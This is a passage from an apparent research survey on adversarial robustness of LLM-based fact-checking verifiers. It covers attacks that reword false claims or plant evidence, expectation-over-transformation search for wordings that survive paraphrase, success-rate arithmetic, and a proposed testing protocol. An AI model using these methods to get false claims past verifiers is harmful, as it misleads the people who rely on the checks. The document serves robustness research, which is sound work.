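| Can set in motion | Private tests on public chatbots, but not customers' questions |
| Trust | An ordinary user with a genuine account |
| Outside the seller's control | Customers' wording, the verifier's model and restatements, search rankings, other people's pages, and other raters' votes |

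Studies of claim attacks omit the last row more often than any other. The seller does not control customers' wording, so a test with verbatim delivery covers only part of the threat.

Louck and colleagues also state that their attack works only if two conditions are met. The false sentence must reach the text the agent reasons over, and it must bear on the criterion the agent is using to decide. Planted evidence in fact-checking must meet equivalent conditions, and most laboratory tests largely guarantee the first condition by putting the documents where the verifier will search.

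Finally, they state the limits of what they measured. The agent calls an installation tool with the wrong package, but the experiments don't show that the installation succeeds. Similarly, most fact-checking studies record wrong verdicts without testing whether anyone believes them.

### Wording that survives retelling

Verbatim tests overstate the threat from attacks that fall apart when someone edits the text. But an attacker who expects editing can look for wording that survives it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed a method for doing this with images, which they call *expectation over transformation*. Earlier attacks on image classifiers often failed when the camera moved or the light changed. The new method simulates many such changes and searches for an image that fools the classifier on average across all of them:

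choose *x*′ to maximise the average over *t* of log *P*(target label | *t*(*x*′))

Here *x*′ is the altered image, *t* is a random change such as a rotation, and *P* is the probability that the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. A second term keeps the altered image close to the original, also on average across these random changes.

Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 altered images under 1,000 random changes each. The classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it from many angles. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photos and a turtle in 2. They did the same with a baseball, which the classifier labeled an espresso in 59 of 100 photos.

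For claims, the random changes are transmission and interpretation. A wording's expected success is

*R*(*x*) = average over *T* and *N* of (*F* × *H*)

*F* is 1 if *V*(*N*(*T*(*x*)), *E*) is the wrong verdict the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. *H* is 1 if *T*(*x*) still asserts the original false claim, and 0 otherwise. *H* depends on *T*(*x*) because that is the text people read.

A researcher can estimate *R*(*x*) by collecting, say, 100 retellings of a post, sending each through the verifier and counting the valid successes. With 25 successes, the estimate would be 25%, give or take about 8.5 percentage points.

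This measure can change which wording looks most dangerous. Suppose wording A fools a verifier 40% of the time verbatim and 10% of the time after editing, while wording B fools it 25% of the time either way, and editing never removes the false claim from either. A test that uses only verbatim copies would rank A as more dangerous. But if people edit 70% of the copies, A succeeds on 19% of them and B on 25%.

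Finding a wording like B takes many queries when the attacker can't see inside the verifier. Athalye and colleagues had full access to the classifier and could calculate how to adjust each pixel, but someone attacking a commercial verifier would have to generate candidate wordings and test each one on simulated retellings. Ten candidates with 20 retellings each would take 200 queries, 20 times CAMOUFLAGE's query budget, so the attacker would probably run the search on a surrogate verifier.

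The method's limits should also carry over to claims. It gives no guarantee outside the simulated changes, so a wording that survives GPT-4o's edits may not survive a real customer's. Making an image survive a wider range of changes generally required altering it more visibly, and no altered image can survive changes that are too drastic. For claims, the equivalent of a drastic change is a customer who asks about the flu in entirely new words, so that only the false idea gets through, perhaps with an invented term such as "amoxi-reset".

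Athalye and colleagues conclude that randomly changing the input is not a secure defence, because an attacker can account for those changes when searching for an adversarial input. Anyone building a verifier that paraphrases every claim before checking it should expect attackers to account for the paraphrasing in the same way.

### One attack, many success rates

Suppose an attack fools the verifier 40% of the time when its rewrites arrive verbatim and 10% of the time after someone edits them. People edit half of them, and 75% of the texts still make the original false claim. If keeping the claim is independent of fooling the verifier, 1,600 attempts would turn out like this:

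| | Attempts | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts on texts that keep the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 800 | 320 | 240 |
| Edited | 800 | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 1,600 | 400 | 300 |

A study of verbatim rewrites would report a success rate of 40%. Including the edited ones lowers it to 25%, and counting only valid successes lowers it again, to 300 out of 1,600, or 18.75%. If the attacker makes ten independent attempts on a claim, the chance of at least one valid success is

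1 − (1 − 0.1875)¹⁰ ≈ 87%

All four figures correctly describe the same attack. Reported alone, 87% would suggest a broken verifier and 18.75% a fairly robust one, so neither figure means much without the number of attempts.

Both independence assumptions matter. The *AtomEval* experiments show that the rewrites that fool a verifier are disproportionately ones that no longer make the false claim. If only half of the 400 wrong verdicts were on valid texts, the success rate would be 12.5% per attempt and about 74% over ten. In the extreme case, if all 400 were on the 400 texts that no longer make the claim, the attack would have no valid successes.

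Attempts on the same claim also tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the 87%, but an attacker who learns from failures could exceed it. Researchers therefore need to run all ten attempts instead of calculating the result from one.

The baseline needs ten attempts, as the attack does. If an ordinary rewording keeps the false claim and fools the verifier 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent rewordings will succeed about 65% of the time. The attack's 87% success rate is only 22 points higher.

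### A protocol for testing

These comparisons suggest how to design a robustness test:

1. *Describe the attacker and a real system.* Say who controls the wording, transmission, interpretation, evidence and judging, and what feedback the attacker gets. State whether the goal is evasion or sabotage. Also say whether the verifier remembers earlier attempts. The surrogate in *DECEIVE-AFC* treats every query separately, but a platform might notice ten near-identical posts from one account.

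2. *Measure natural rewording first.* Use real retellings where possible, in the proportions in which they occur. Magomere and colleagues provide 14 kinds of edit but not how common each one is, so a simple average of their results wouldn't describe what a platform receives. They call the heaviest version of an edit the "worst case", but it isn't always the most harmful. Heavy typos cost the DistilRoBERTa retriever 13.9 points, while light ones cost it 15.8.

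3. *Keep some kinds of rewording out of training.* Gilmer and colleagues recommend this because a defence may work only on the changes its developers expected. They tested a leading defence for recognizing handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under its own rules. When they altered only the background and left the digits readable, its accuracy was 0%.

4. *Test both fixed and adaptive attackers.* A fixed attacker, unlike an adaptive one, prepares the texts before the defence exists. Stopping the fixed attacker has some value if the operator can update the verifier faster than attackers can change tactics. It doesn't show that the defence will last. The simplification defence against CAMOUFLAGE has passed only the easier of these tests.

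5. *Check meaning on the successes themselves.* Raters should see the text that readers would receive and should not know the verdict. Report separately any texts that are vaguer but still false, or true but misleading.

6. *Report each stage.* Count how many texts still make the false claim after transmission, how many the verifier restates correctly, how often it finds the evidence it needs, and how often the verdict is wrong. For planted evidence, count how often the pages appear in search results before counting how often they mislead the verifier. A single total can't tell an operator whether to fix the search or the model.

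7. *Report several query budgets.* Results for one, five, ten and fifty attempts would show whether the attack depends on persistence. Give the natural baseline the same number, and submit each unchanged claim equally often to measure the verifier's own randomness.

8. *Give both the average and the worst case.* The average covers the wordings people are likely to submit, and the worst case covers the best wording the attacker can find within the budget. Repeat the test on several models. In the study by Louck and colleagues, the attack's success ranged from none to all across eight model versions, so a result for one of them would have said little about the others.

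For an attacker who writes the post but not the retellings, the worst case should be the highest *R*(*x*) among the wordings the attacker could find. The maximum is taken only over the attacker's choices, while *R*(*x*) averages over everyone else's. Taking the worst retelling as well would mean assuming that customers are helping the attacker. That assumption is useful for finding bugs but not for estimating risk.

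With 400 claims, ten wordings of each and 20 retellings of each wording, a single run of the full protocol takes 80,000 checks. In a smaller study, researchers could test the retellings on a random subset of claims, as long as they chose the subset before seeing which attacks worked.

### Uncertainty scores that account for paraphrases

A verifier could also report when its verdict depends on the wording. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to do this for multiple-choice questions. Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. It scores each answer by how unlikely it seems and keeps every answer that scores below a threshold. It sets the threshold on questions with known answers, so that the set will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

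An ordinary score uses one wording of the question. Xin and colleagues generate several paraphrases and combine their scores by taking a plain average, an average weighted toward the closest paraphrases, or the highest score.

Suppose a verifier gives the flu claim a 90% probability of being false in one wording, 80% in another and 40% in a third. If each score is 1 minus the probability, the scores for "false" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.3, which largely hides the third wording's high score. The worst-case score is 0.6, but a single bad paraphrase can also raise it, and using it tends to produce larger, less informative prediction sets. Averaging and taking the worst case each need their own threshold.

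On seven question-answering benchmarks, the new method produced answer sets up to two to four times smaller than those from methods based on the model's raw probabilities. The sets generally contained the right answer about as often as intended, even when only the test questions were reworded. Most of the reduction in size came from a small added classifier rather than from combining paraphrases, though the paraphrases made the results more stable. None of the tests involved fact-checking or an attacker.

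An attacker would undermine the guarantee, which assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If only the new questions are reworded, the guarantee also requires that paraphrasing a reworded question produces the same range of texts as paraphrasing the original. A vague rewrite breaks this condition. For example, if an attacker replaces "the Malaysian plover" with "the species", no faithful paraphrase will restore the bird's name.

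The guarantee is also an average. A verifier whose sets contain the right verdict for 90% of claims could still fail on every claim from attackers if those made up a tenth of the total. Paraphrase-aware scores are therefore better for deciding which claims to send to a person than for certifying that a verifier is secure. A robustness test could measure how often an attack leaves the verifier with one confident wrong verdict and how often it leaves several possible verdicts, since only the second outcome would trigger a review.

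### Worst cases and likely cases

The main argument for worst-case testing is that attackers retry and improve. A flaw that only one wording in 100 exploits is harmless if customers only hit on that wording by accident, but an attacker who finds it can post it repeatedly and share it with others. Tests with weak attacks have also misled researchers. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences for image classifiers that later work showed to be less robust than reported.

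But protecting against the worst case can make ordinary results worse. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased errors on unaltered images. Fact-checking has the same trade-off. Training on edited numbers made one verifier slightly less accurate on claims that remained true. Attackers also tend to use the easiest method that works. The seller has little reason to search for a wording that survives 20 retellings if inventing a new brand of pill gets past the verifier immediately.

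Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, suggests weighting the two kinds of accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In an example from earlier work on images, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The same calculation works for verifiers. Suppose verifier A is right on 90% of ordinary claims and 50% of attacks, while verifier B is right on 88% and 70%. If attacks make up a share *p* of all claims, B is more accurate overall when

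0.02 × (1 − *p*) < 0.20 × *p*

which means when *p* is above about 9%. If a mistake on an attack does three times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 3%.

Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for fact-checking, and it will change over time because people copy wordings that succeed. The operator of a verifier can still judge where attacks are most plausible. A platform that automatically labels every post receives the attacker's exact text, so its operator should give more weight to the worst wording an attacker could find. A chatbot that answers customers' questions about flu receives mostly unplanned wording, so its operator would do better to test many ordinary phrasings, including leading questions, and to look for topics on which a search might return only an attacker's pages.
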